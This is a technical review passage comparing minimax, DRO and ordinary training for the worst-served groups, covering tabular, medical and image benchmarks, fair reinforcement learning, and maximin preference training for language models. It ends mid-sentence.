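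The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. They tuned both adversarial reweighting and DRO without group labels, choosing the settings with the best overall AUC. The table compares the lowest AUC of any group under each method.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | DRO | Adversarial reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
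| Adult (income) | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC (law school) | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

Adversarial reweighting beat DRO on all three datasets. Compared with ordinary training, it gained about one point on Adult and LSAC but lost 1.6 points on COMPAS. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that it did worse on COMPAS because race is hard to infer from the other information in that dataset and the labels are noisy. A linear model could predict race from the inputs and labels with 61% accuracy on COMPAS, compared with 90% on Adult and 94% on LSAC. The Adult and LSAC figures overstate how well the model can infer race, since most people in both datasets are white and always guessing "white" would also score well.

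Mislabelling still affected the method, even with a restricted adversary. When the researchers randomly flipped labels in the Adult dataset, the method and DRO (with s = 0.2) performed almost equally until more than 20% of labels were wrong. Beyond that point, DRO's performance fell much further.

### Estimating the minimum share

DRO and CVaR require a value for s, which seems difficult to obtain if nobody may record group membership. *Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) suggests randomised response, a survey technique that keeps each participant's true answer private. Each participant tosses a coin and answers truthfully on tails. On heads, they toss again and give the protected group's answer on heads and the other answer on tails. If β is the share of people who give the protected group's answer, the group's true share is 2β − 1/2. When 30% give that answer, the group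 makes up about 10% of participants. With 1,000 participants, the standard error of that estimate is about three percentage points, so a small group needs a large survey. The surveyor must also already know which group to ask about, so the method loses some of the appeal of protecting groups nobody has named.

They also question whether the examples with the highest losses should get the most weight, because an example can have a high loss even though no small change to the model would reduce it. Their method computes the direction in which the model should change to help the worst-served fraction s. It then weights each example by how closely the change that would reduce that example's loss matches this direction, and gives zero weight to examples whose change conflicts with it. An example with a low loss can therefore gain weight if learning from it helps the people served worst.

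The proposed method was tested on data about bar exam results, with four groups defined by race and sex. The smallest group had 2.74% of the examples. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% with the proposed method, 57.1% with CVaR and 56.1% with chi-squared DRO. Blind Pareto Fairness, an earlier method that guarantees every example a minimum weight, reached 75.9%, and a minimax method that used the group labels reached 78.7%.

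The chi-squared result is partly due to the squared radius. At a share of 2.74%, that radius is about 1,260, which is large enough to protect every group that makes up at least 0.08% of the data. But CVaR used the correct share and did almost as badly, perhaps because it learned from so few examples at a time.

The main comparison also leaves out ordinary training. On Adult, the new method's worst-group accuracy was 79.8%. In the earlier experiments with minimax training, ordinary logistic regression was 80.5% accurate for men, the worse-served sex. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the groups and models differ, so it is unclear whether the new method improves on ordinary training on this dataset.

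### Learned groups and social groups

None of these methods is guaranteed to find the groups that a regulator or a community would care about. For example, the worst-served tenth of loan applicants may be people of every ethnicity who have irregular incomes. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using their method for loans, criminal justice or admissions because the people it protects may differ from those who have historically faced discrimination. Protecting every possible group of a given size also protects any social group of that size, but the bound on that group's loss can be so loose that training concentrates on other people.

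Several recent methods try to find groups in the data first:

- *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) assumes that the population is a mixture of hidden subgroups and learns them together with the predictions. The paper keeps these subgroups separate from the social groups it uses to check the results.
- *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) learns to sort people into groups and trains a separate model for each. No group should do better under a single shared model or under another group's model. This guarantee covers the learned groups, so a racial minority spread across them could still do worse.
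- *ProME* (2026) builds artificial training environments to stand in for the missing groups.

Another option is to infer people's actual social groups from related information. According to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), these guesses are useful for estimating gaps between groups, although they introduce errors.

Methods that train without group labels often still need them to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. The trimming experiments in *DORO* selected the model with the best worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses group labels to select the final version of every method it compares, including those designed to work without them. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) tests a method that adds a small correction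 to a trained classifier's outputs. It reports higher worst-group accuracy whether all, some or none of the groups are known during model selection.

Selecting the model with the lowest CVaR requires no group labels, but if the loss is the error rate, the zero-one equivalence means this rule just picks the most accurate model. Zhai and colleagues tried several label-free selection rules for *DORO*, including the lowest CVaR with and without trimming, and found none satisfactory.

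## Checking whether the objective improves on ordinary training

Minimax training takes more computation than ordinary training and usually lowers average accuracy somewhat. In many comparisons, it also fails to achieve its aim of better results for the worst-off group on new data. Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?* They prove that under two conditions, ordinary training already gives every group the lowest risk that any model in the class could give it, so no other objective can lower the worst group's training risk.

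### When ordinary training is already minimax

The first condition is that the inputs reveal the groups, so that some function in the class can work out which group each person belongs to. This is automatic if group membership is itself an input. The second condition is that the class is flexible enough to combine its own members. If it contains f, g and h, it must also contain

h(x)f(x) + (1 − h(x))g(x).

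When h is 1 for one group and 0 for everyone else, this combination uses f for that group and g for the rest. A decision tree can do this by splitting on group membership first.

Suppose ordinary training has selected model g, but another model f has a lower risk for group A. By the two conditions, the class also contains a model that uses f for group A and g for everyone else. This combined model lowers group A's average loss and leaves everyone else's losses unchanged, so its overall average loss is lower than g's. But ordinary training selects the model with the lowest average loss, so no such f can exist.

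The size of group A doesn't matter, because lowering its risk doesn't raise any other group's risk. A model that gives every group its lowest possible risk is also leximin, because no other model can have a lower highest group risk, second-highest group risk, and so on down the ranking.

A model that is given each person's group can still fit one group badly if it is too rigid. Suppose an input x is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the true value is x for 90% of people and −x for the other 10%. A linear model can add a constant for minority members, but it has the same slope for both groups. Ordinary training sets the slope to 0.8, which gives the majority a risk of 0.04 and the minority a risk of 3.24. Minimax sets it to 0, which gives both groups a risk of 1. A more flexible model is the better remedy here, because a separate slope for each group would predict everyone perfectly.

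Singh and colleagues also cover groups that the inputs only partly reveal. If a function in the class can pick out some of a group's members without including any outsiders, ordinary training is optimal for those members, but this guarantee doesn't extend to the rest of the group. In the 90/10 example, suppose an extra input identifies 60% of the minority. Ordinary training then predicts 1 for them and 0.04 for everyone else. The minority's risk falls from 0.81 to 0.37, but the average loss for its unidentified members rises from 0.81 to 0.92. Minimax would predict 0.39 for everyone not identified, which would lower the minority's risk to 0.15.

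Even when the inputs don't reveal the groups, ordinary training can be minimax if people with the same inputs have the same outcome probabilities in every group and the model is flexible enough to learn those probabilities.

### The test on 36 datasets

To test whether this happens in practice, Singh and colleagues compared ordinary training with Diana and colleagues' minimax game on 36 tabular datasets, with a row for each person and a column for each characteristic. They used five types of model, including random forests (which average many decision trees) and neural networks. In the main experiments, the models received group membership as an input, so the first condition held by design.

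A standard significance test can't show that two methods perform equally well, because it may miss a difference for lack of data. The researchers therefore used two tests that start by assuming a difference of at least 0.01, or one percentage point of accuracy. The equivalence test assumes that the two methods' worst-group results differ by at least this much, and the non-inferiority test assumes that ordinary training is worse by at least this much. A p-value below 0.05 rejects the assumption. The table gives the p-values on new data.

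| Model | Accuracy: not inferior | Accuracy: equivalent | Log-loss: not inferior | Log-loss: equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | <0.001 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Linear support vector classifier | <0.001 | 0.99 | <0.001 | 1.00 |
| Decision tree, depth 8 | <0.001 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| Random forest | <0.001 | 0.20 | 0.003 | 0.22 |
| Neural network | <0.001 | 0.92 | <0.001 | 1.00 |

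Ordinary training passed the non-inferiority test in accuracy with every type of model, but it did not pass the equivalence test with any of them on either measure. In these tests, a p-value above 0.5 means that the average difference was larger than the margin. For neural networks and linear support vector classifiers, equivalence failed because ordinary training beat minimax by more than a point. Minimax had a clear advantage only for logistic regression, and only in log-loss.

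Some of ordinary training's apparent success may come from the minimax algorithm's failure to find the true minimax model. That model would have the lowest possible worst-group loss on its training data. Yet for four of the five types of model, ordinary training gave a lower worst-group log-loss on that data, by more than 0.01 on average. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm has no convergence guarantee when the loss is non-convex.

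For this reason, they also trained a separate model for each group. On the training data, random forests trained on everyone were equivalent to the separate models on both measures, and neural networks were equivalent in accuracy. On new data, neural networks were still equivalent in accuracy, but the result for random forests was inconclusive (p = 0.29).

The theorem also implies that ordinary training should do worse with less flexible models, and results for decision trees give some support for this. Ordinary training was equivalent to minimax in training accuracy for trees of depth 8 (p = 0.03) and depth 4 (p = 0.008), but the test did not establish equivalence at depth 2 (p = 0.14). A tree of depth 2 uses at most two splits to classify each person, and splitting by group takes up one of them.

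When the researchers removed group membership from the inputs, ordinary training still passed the non-inferiority test for accuracy on new data with all four model types. Random forests also passed the equivalence test (p = 0.006). These results are encouraging where the law forbids using group membership as an input.

The 36 datasets contain only 22 distinct prediction problems. Twenty-four of the datasets come from one US census survey. They cover three prediction tasks in each of four states, with groups defined once by sex and once by race. The tests treat all 36 datasets as independent, so the p-values overstate the strength of the evidence.

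### Tree ensembles, hospital records and medical images

In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) trained more than 340,000 configurations of 17 methods on eight tabular datasets, each divided into four groups by two attributes such as race and sex. Ensembles of decision trees, trained only to minimize average loss, generally matched or beat the fairness and DRO methods in worst-group accuracy. XGBoost, a widely used tree ensemble, significantly outperformed group DRO and chi-squared DRO on three of the four largest datasets. The best of the other methods beat the best tree ensemble on only two datasets, and neither difference was statistically significant.

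However, the DRO methods all used neural networks, because existing versions don't work with trees. The study is good evidence for trying a tree ensemble first on tabular data, but it can't separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the model. The trees also took much less computing time. On the largest dataset, 12,000 XGBoost runs took one day on a single processor, or about 7 seconds each. For chi-squared DRO, 3,250 runs took 58 days of GPU time, or about 26 minutes each.

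In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used hospital records to predict deaths, long stays and readmissions. They grouped patients by race and ethnicity, sex, or age, then compared ordinary training on all patients with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, worst-group model selection and five versions of distributionally robust optimization (DRO). With few exceptions, no alternative beat ordinary training for any group.

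Several of the exceptions concerned calibration, or how closely predicted risks match actual rates. For example, when models were trained to predict hospital deaths from Stanford's records, ordinary training gave a calibration error of 0.0065 for Black patients, and balanced sampling reduced it by 0.0035. Separate models improved calibration for the two youngest age groups.

With age groups, DRO made predictions worse, especially for younger patients. The choice of loss probably contributed. Groups in which more patients die tend to have a higher average log-loss, so minimising the highest group loss directs training towards older patients. One version of DRO first subtracted from each group's loss the loss of a baseline that predicts the group's overall death rate for every member. This amounts to maximin gain over the baseline, and it worsened predictions the least of the five versions.

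The study could also have missed real improvements in small groups. The youngest group had 24,638 patients, but only about 170 of them died, and only a quarter of the patients were in the test set. The confidence interval for that group's AUC ran from 0.64 to 0.80.

*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared eleven algorithms, including group DRO and balanced resampling, on ten medical imaging datasets, training more than 7,000 models. None was significantly better than ordinary training in worst-group AUC, either on the original type of data or on scans from other locations or with other imaging protocols. The highest-ranked method, SWAD, averages a network's weights over many points in training and uses no group labels.

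Their significance test compares average ranks. With eleven algorithms and 20 combinations of dataset and attribute, two algorithms' average ranks would have to differ by about 3.4 places for the difference to be significant. A modest but consistent benefit could easily be too small to reach that threshold.

### Groups that depend on the true outcome

Minimax is more likely to help when a group is defined partly by the true outcome. If one group consists of patients who will die, a model can identify its members only by predicting deaths perfectly. The first condition in Singh and colleagues' theorem then fails on any realistic prediction task. The 90/10 example is an extreme case because the true value alone determines the group.

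In *OxonFair*, Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested this with XGBoost on the Adult income data. They formed four groups from sex and actual income class. The table gives accuracy on new data.

| Method | Lowest group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.6% | 86.6% |
| Minimax training | 77.9% | 84.1% |
| Separate thresholds by sex | 80.5% | 84.6% |

Minimax raised the lowest group accuracy by 18 points and lowered overall accuracy by 2.5 points. This agrees with Martinez and colleagues' results on intensive care deaths, which also used the outcome to define the groups.

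But the third method, which used held-out data to choose a decision threshold for each sex, did better than minimax on both measures without changing the trained model. High earners are the rarer class in Adult, so an ordinary model tends to miss them. A lower threshold catches more of them but also produces more false positives. A designer can make that trade-off directly, without a minimax algorithm. The comparison is less useful where the law forbids different thresholds for men and women, although a single lower threshold may still provide some of the gain.

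### Neural networks that fit every training example

Large neural networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, which leaves group DRO almost no training loss to reduce. When losses can't be negative, the average loss for a group with share pₖ of the data is at most the overall average loss divided by pₖ. If the overall average training loss is 0.0001, even a group with 1% of the data has an average training loss of at most 0.01. As the overall average approaches zero, so does every group's average, whatever weights the algorithm gives the groups. The network can still do badly on new data from one of the groups.

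*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) found that plain group DRO failed because the networks fit the training data perfectly, leaving no training errors for the group weights to act on. Penalising large network weights much more heavily than usual, or stopping training early, prevented the perfect fit and let the group weights affect what the network learned. Worst-group accuracy then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task, while average accuracy stayed high.

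These gains are much larger than those on hospital data, but the tasks are different. In Waterbirds, one of the image tasks, the network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a network can do well on average by relying on the background. The worst-served groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. In CelebA, the other image task, the groups are defined by hair colour and sex.

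Singh and colleagues' theorem concerns training risk, so it doesn't contradict these results. A network that fits every training image is already minimax on those images, and the differences between groups appear only on new ones.

Balanced sampling is an alternative to group DRO, and it produced most of the worst group's gain in Martinez and colleagues' intensive care experiment. However, it amounts to minimax training with fixed, equal group weights, so it shares group DRO's weakness when a network fits every training example.

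A different approach is to adjust only the network's last layer, using data that the network has not already fitted. Delaney and colleagues train a network with two outputs, one for the prediction and one for the person's group. Both are linear functions of the same features B(x), which the earlier layers compute. If the outputs have weights w_f and w_g, subtracting an adjustment t for each group gives a new last layer with weights

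w_f − t·w_g.

The researchers choose t on held-out data. The final network has the same structure as an ordinary one and doesn't need anyone's group as an input.

They tested this on 26 CelebA attributes by requiring a minimum true positive rate for both sexes. With a minimum of 90%, average accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 77.6% for a standard network whose single threshold they shifted to meet the same requirement. With a minimum of 50%, the difference was 0.9 percentage points. The comparison did not include group DRO, but it suggests that a network's earlier layers can learn features useful for both groups without a worst-group objective.

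Overfitting causes the same problem in tabular data. Delaney and colleagues trained a decision tree that classified every training example in Adult correctly, so a standard method for equalising true positive rates had no gap to correct. On new data, the gap was 8.8 percentage points. Using held-out data for the correction reduced the gap to 1.1 points and left accuracy at 81%.

### Choosing which trained model to keep

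Any training method produces many candidate models, because researchers try different settings and stopping points. Zong and colleagues compared three rules for choosing among models from ordinary training. The first selects the model with the best overall performance. The second selects the Pareto-optimal model with the best worst-group AUC. The third selects the model closest to an ideal point, which combines the best result that any candidate achieves for each group.

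The worst-group selection rule ranked about 1.5 out of 3 on average for worst-group AUC on new data, compared with about 2.5 for the overall rule. This difference was statistically significant, and the worst-group rule's overall AUC was not significantly lower. Changing the selection rule for an ordinary model therefore produced a significant improvement, while changing the training algorithm did not.

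If researchers select a minimax model by worst-group accuracy and an ordinarily trained model by average accuracy, they may credit the minimax objective with a gain that comes from the selection rule.

Worst-group selection doesn't always help. When Pfohl and colleagues predicted hospital deaths, selecting models by worst-group AUC raised overall AUC by about 0.007 but did not improve the worst group's AUC, and it made overall calibration worse. Gardner and colleagues found that overall and worst-group accuracy usually rise together on tabular data, with a median correlation of 0.87, so selecting the most accurate model is often good enough.

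Choosing models by CVaR instead of overall accuracy can lower worst-group accuracy. Gardner and colleagues found a significant drop for group DRO and chi-squared DRO models, but tree ensembles did about equally well under both rules.

Small validation groups also make the selected model look better than it is. With 100 validation examples and a true accuracy of 80%, a group's measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 points. If 50 models were equally good and their measurement errors were independent, the best-looking one would score about 9 points too high on average. In practice, the models share the same validation examples, so the exaggeration is usually smaller, but a fair comparison still needs a separate test set.

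### Overfitting to small groups

A minimax objective can give a small group a lot of weight, and the model may then fit chance patterns in that group's examples. *To Pool or Not To Pool* (Cousins, Kumar and Venkatasubramanian, 2024) calls this problem "overfitting to fairness". Standard guarantees for such objectives bound each group's overfitting using only that group's sample size.

Cousins and colleagues derive tighter limits by using the other groups' data as well. A shared model has to do reasonably well for every group that the objective counts, which rules out many models that would fit the small group's sample by chance. They measure the remaining scope for overfitting by how well the allowed models can match random positive and negative signs. In a regression example with groups of 6,500, 3,000 and 500 people, considering the other groups reduced this measure by about 26% for the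 smallest group and 39% for the middle one, but barely changed it for the largest.

They also compared shared and separate logistic regression models on simulated data. The three groups made up 75%, 20% and 5% of the sample, and the relationships between inputs and outcomes differed slightly between groups. For the two smaller groups, the shared models almost always had lower risk on new data. A separate model was better for the smallest group only at the largest sample size, when that group had about 1,638 examples.

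The researchers designed the simulation so that small groups would benefit from shared data, so the result doesn't show how often this happens with real groups. A simpler case shows what it depends on. Suppose a small group has m examples and its outcomes have variance σ². The group's true mean differs by d from the majority's mean, which is known precisely. Under squared loss, estimating the small group's mean from its own data adds an expected σ²/m to its risk, while using the majority's mean adds d². The separate estimate is better when

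m > σ²/d².

With a variance of 1, the group needs more than 100 examples when the difference is 0.1 and more than four when it is 0.5. Separate models are therefore a better option for groups that are large or very different from the rest.

### What to try before minimax training

Before adopting a minimax method, a designer should train at least three simpler alternatives: a well-tuned ordinary model, a model trained with balanced groups, and a separate model for each group. If the data are tabular, the ordinary models should include a tree ensemble. All of them need comparable tuning and the same selection rule.

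The separate models also limit how much minimax could gain. No shared model from the same class can give a group a lower training risk than that group's own best model. If h is the ordinary model, minimax can therefore lower the highest training risk by at most

maxₖ Rₖ(h) − maxₖ Rₖ*.

If the worst group's risk on the training data is 0.30 under ordinary training, and the highest risk among models trained separately for each group is 0.29, minimax can lower the worst group's risk by at most 0.01. This limit doesn't apply to new data, where the separate models may overfit, so the designer should check risks on both the training data and new data.

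| Result | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are high in training, even with flexible separate models | Noise or uninformative inputs | Collect better inputs |
| Errors are low in training but high for one group on new data | Overfitting or too few examples | Regularise more or collect more data from that group |
| A more flexible shared model does as well as the separate models | The first model was too rigid | Keep ordinary training with the flexible model |
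| Balanced training removes most of the shortfall | The group's small share of the data | Use the balanced model |
| A shared model still does much worse than separate ones on new data | A conflict between the groups | Try minimax training |

Pfohl and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the first two cases. They recommend larger samples or more informative data when ordinary training doesn't serve a group well enough.

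The last case is most likely when the law forbids using group membership as an input and the same inputs predict different outcomes in different groups. Even then, the designer should compare the minimax model with the best permitted alternative on data not used for training or selection. If the worst group is small, that comparison may need more test data than the designer has.

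## Applying these objectives to sequential decisions and language models

The models discussed so far make one prediction per person. A system that acts repeatedly, such as a taxi dispatcher, gives each person a stream of rewards instead. Reinforcement learning trains such a system by trial and error to produce a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. Ordinary training maximises the expected total reward. To use a welfare function, researchers total each person's rewards separately, treat the totals as people's benefits and maximise the function's value.

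### Welfare of expectations or expected welfare

Rewards depend partly on chance, so a designer has to decide whether to average over chance before or after applying the welfare function. Suppose a policy tosses a coin to give two users rewards of either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Each user's expected reward is 0.5, so the minimum expected reward is 0.5. But one user always gets nothing, so the expected minimum reward is 0.

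Taking the minimum and the expectation in either order has awkward consequences. The expected minimum ranks a policy that gives each user 0.4 for certain above the coin toss, although the toss gives both users more in expectation. The minimum of the expectations ranks the toss higher, but once the coin has landed, it scores either outcome, (1, 0) or (0, 1), at 0, so a system that re-evaluated at that point would favour another toss.

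John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem explains why this is hard to avoid. As *The Sign Estimator* (2025) summarises it, social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities if individuals and society both rank gambles by expected utility, society treats everyone alike, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. The order of averaging makes no difference for a sum. An objective that favours the worst-off must violate at least one of these conditions.

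Whether an objective is applied to expected or realized benefits matters a lot when a single draw decides who gets a scarce treatment. It matters little when each user faces thousands of small independent draws, because each user's total ends up close to its expectation. The classroom lottery and the citizens' assemblies discussed earlier applied leximin to people's chances, which treats a fair chance as the benefit.

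### Learning a fair policy

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) applies the generalised Gini function to users' expected totals, giving the lowest total the largest weight. The method learns policies for many sets of weights at once, so someone can choose the weights after training.

It builds on Q-learning, in which a network estimates the future reward from each action. Here the network outputs a list for each action, with one estimate per user, and takes the Gini weights as an extra input. A version called FN-MDQ also takes the running total of what each user has received so far. Training repeats four steps:

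1. Choose an action, usually the one whose list has the highest welfare score and occasionally a random one.
2. Store the resulting rewards, the new situation and the updated running totals.
3. Draw a sample of stored steps and pair them with random sets of weights.
4. For each stored step, find the next action with the highest welfare score. Add that action's discounted estimates to the rewards received, and move the network's original estimates towards the result.

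The running totals can change which action is best. Suppose one user has received 10 and the other nothing. One action would now give them (0, 10) and another (5, 5). With Gini weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and counting only future rewards, (5, 5) scores 5 and (0, 10) scores 2. With past rewards included, the totals become (15, 5) and (10, 10), which score 7 and 10, so the action that gives (0, 10) is better. However, the paper's update formula applies the welfare function only to the estimated future rewards, which would select (5, 5). An implementation has to add the running totals before scoring.

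Memory mainly helps a policy raise expected welfare. Suppose two users' totals are equally likely to be (10, 2) or (2, 10), and the policy has one more unit to give. A policy that remembers the totals gives the unit to the user who is behind, so the lower total is always 3. If the policy tosses a coin instead, each user's expected total is still 6.5, but the lower total averages only 2.5. In general, a policy without memory can match the expected discounted totals of any policy with memory if it can choose at random.

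Siddique and colleagues also prove that random policies can achieve higher welfare than deterministic ones, as in the coin toss. FNS-MDQ, their algorithm for random policies, multiplies each action's estimates by its probability, applies the Gini function to each product and adds up the results. Because the Gini function scales with its inputs, this equals the average of the actions' separate welfare scores. For the coin toss, the formula gives 0.2, the same as either outcome alone, whereas applying the Gini function to the expectations gives 0.5. The update therefore doesn't reward randomising, even though that was its purpose.

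The welfare-optimising methods were tested in three simulations, in which the "users" were respectively two endangered species, three kinds of resource and seven products in an online shop. They scored higher on welfare than three existing methods in every simulation, which is unsurprising because the existing methods don't optimise welfare. Comparisons between versions of the new methods are more informative. In the species simulation, adding memory improved the results, and adding random choice improved them further.

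### Adjusting a policy after training

Retraining a policy for every new fairness objective takes a lot of compute. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* instead leaves the trained policy unchanged and multiplies each action's probability by e^(Q/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Q is the estimated welfare gain from the action, and a larger β keeps the result closer to the original policy.

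A second, smaller network learns Q from runs of the original policy with some random actions mixed in. Its reward at each step is the increase in the welfare of the running totals. These increases add up to the welfare of the final totals, so the network learns expected welfare. The paper's stated goal is the welfare of the expected totals, which it treats as equivalent to expected welfare, but the coin toss shows that they can differ.

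In the species simulation, the adjusted policies had the most even populations and the highest minimum population. The results were less encouraging in a harvesting simulation with four crops. The table shows the results for PPO, a widely used training algorithm.

| Policy | Total reward | Worst-off crop | Best-off crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| Adjusted afterwards | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
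| Trained on the Gini function | 483 | 52 | 203 |

The adjustment raised the total and made the overall spread slightly more even, but the worst-off crop still got almost nothing. One likely reason is that multiplying a probability has little effect on actions the original policy almost never takes. Training on the Gini function from the start wasn't reliable either, since it left the worst-off crop with 0.05 or less under two other algorithms.

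### Many participants who share resources

*Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) studies a platform with many participants, such as taxi drivers. Each driver's situation changes separately, but the drivers compete for the same passengers. The objective combines the platform's expected reward with a welfare function of the drivers' expected total rewards.

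If the participants are interchangeable, the designer can maximise the platform's reward plus the participants' average reward, using a policy that ignores the participants' identities. Randomly shuffling the participants' roles under any policy gives each of them the average expected total, and this can't lower a welfare function that favours equality. Maximin and the generalised Gini function therefore lead to the same solution.

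This equality holds only in expectation. If two drivers compete for one fare worth 10, a lottery gives each an expected 5, but one of them still earns nothing. The theorem also doesn't cover drivers whose differences affect their rewards.

The result makes large problems easier because the policy needs only the number of participants in each situation. With 100 drivers in 10 zones, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to place the individual drivers but only about 4 trillion sets of counts. The policy sets how many drivers take each action, and a random rule assigns individual drivers to those actions. Tu and colleagues tested this on machine replacement and on a taxi simulation based on New York trip records, and reported better trade-offs between fairness and efficiency than the benchmark methods.

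### How pooled preferences hide a minority

Developers commonly train language models on people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns a score r for each response that predicts their choices. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that someone prefers response A to response B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

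The language model then learns to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

Suppose 80% of people choose A nine times out of ten, and the other 20% choose B nine times out of ten. In the pooled data, A wins 74% of comparisons, so the reward model scores A about 1.05 higher than B. Training then favours A for everyone. The minority's choices only reduce the gap from the 2.2 it would be with the majority's choices alone.

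*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect with two groups of annotators simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted one group's choices with 70% accuracy. When that group was outnumbered 10 to 1, accuracy fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing, while accuracy for the majority was 72%.

### Maximin and group-robust training

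Chakraborty and colleagues learn a reward model for each group of annotators. If the groups are unknown, the algorithm alternates between assigning each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices and refitting the reward models. Training then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current language model and updates the language model to raise that group's reward.

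They tested this on Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, using three pairs of simulated groups. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the trained model's answer over the original model's when judging by the preferences of the minority group in the skewed data.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
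| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |

The maximin models learned from groups of equal size, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. Their win rates are 2 to 8 points higher than that row's, but each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points because the test used only 50 prompts.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model itself to predict which response people chose, without separate reward models. The paper's objective minimises the highest DPO loss of any group, and the prompt includes the user's group.

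At each step, the algorithm draws an example and multiplies its group's weight by e^(ηℓ/p), where ℓ is the loss, p is the group's share of the data and η is a step size. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and updates the language model using the group's new weight. Dividing by p compensates for small groups being drawn less often. On opinion data from groups around the world, Ramesh and colleagues report better results for the worst-served groups and smaller gaps between groups. They acknowledge that the objective may be too conservative and lower average performance.

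Because the prompt reveals the group, a flexible enough model could answer each group differently. Singh and colleagues' theorem implies that ordinary training would then already minimise every group's training loss, so the minimax objective mainly helps when the model is too limited to fit all the groups.

### When the worst-off group is small

A separate reward model for a small group has little data to learn from. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that with maximin training, the minority's results came close to the majority's only when the minority share reached about 20%. Their alternative learns shared features from everyone's choices and only a small set of weights for each group.

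They tested it with two synthetic groups, using GPT-2 for film reviews and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for school mathematics problems. In the mathematics task, both groups valued correctness, but the majority preferred short answers and the minority preferred step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score.

| Minority share | Reviews: maximin | Reviews: shared features | Mathematics: maximin | Mathematics: shared features |
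|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Maximin training with the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.42 on mathematics, and both methods fell well short of those scores. Sharing features helped most when the minority was small, but separate reward models did better on mathematics once the minority reached 15%. The researchers designed the groups to share a preference, and real groups may have less in common.

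Some language-model research applies welfare functions to things other than groups of people. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) gives extra weight to the criteria on which a response scores badly, such as political bias. *GTALIGN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) maximises the geometric mean of the user's welfare and the language model's own "welfare", 40% of which measures whether the model's reasoning follows a required format and contains a sound payoff matrix. Prioritising the lower of these two scores does not amount to prioritising a disadvantaged person.

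### Rewards without a common scale

Maximin compares one group's reward with another's, but people's choices don't determine the level of either reward. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two options, so adding a constant to all of a group's rewards doesn't change the group's predicted choices.

The constant can still change the outcome. Suppose group 1 scores responses X and Y at 2 and 0, and group 2 scores them at 0 and 1. Ignoring the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the maximin policy produces X a third of the time, which gives both groups an expected reward of 0.67. If we add 1 to both of group 2's scores, it produces X two thirds of the time. If we add 2 or more, it always produces X, so group 2 never gets the response it prefers.

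Multiplying the scores causes a similar problem. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) points out that rescaling or shifting a reward leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, so researchers can't compare quantities based on two rewards unless the scales match. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gaps between scores measure how consistently people choose, so a group that cares deeply but disagrees internally will have small gaps.

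This also undermines a lemma in Mukherjee and colleagues' paper, which says the worst-off group is the one with the least decisive preferences. Adding 10 to all of that group's scores could make another group the worst off without changing how decisive anyone's preferences are.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) distinguishes aggregation rules that are unaffected by shifting rewards from those unaffected by rescaling them. Being unaffected by a constant added to everyone's scores is not enough, because maximin has this property and still fails when only one group's scores shift.

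Researchers have tried several ways around the problem:

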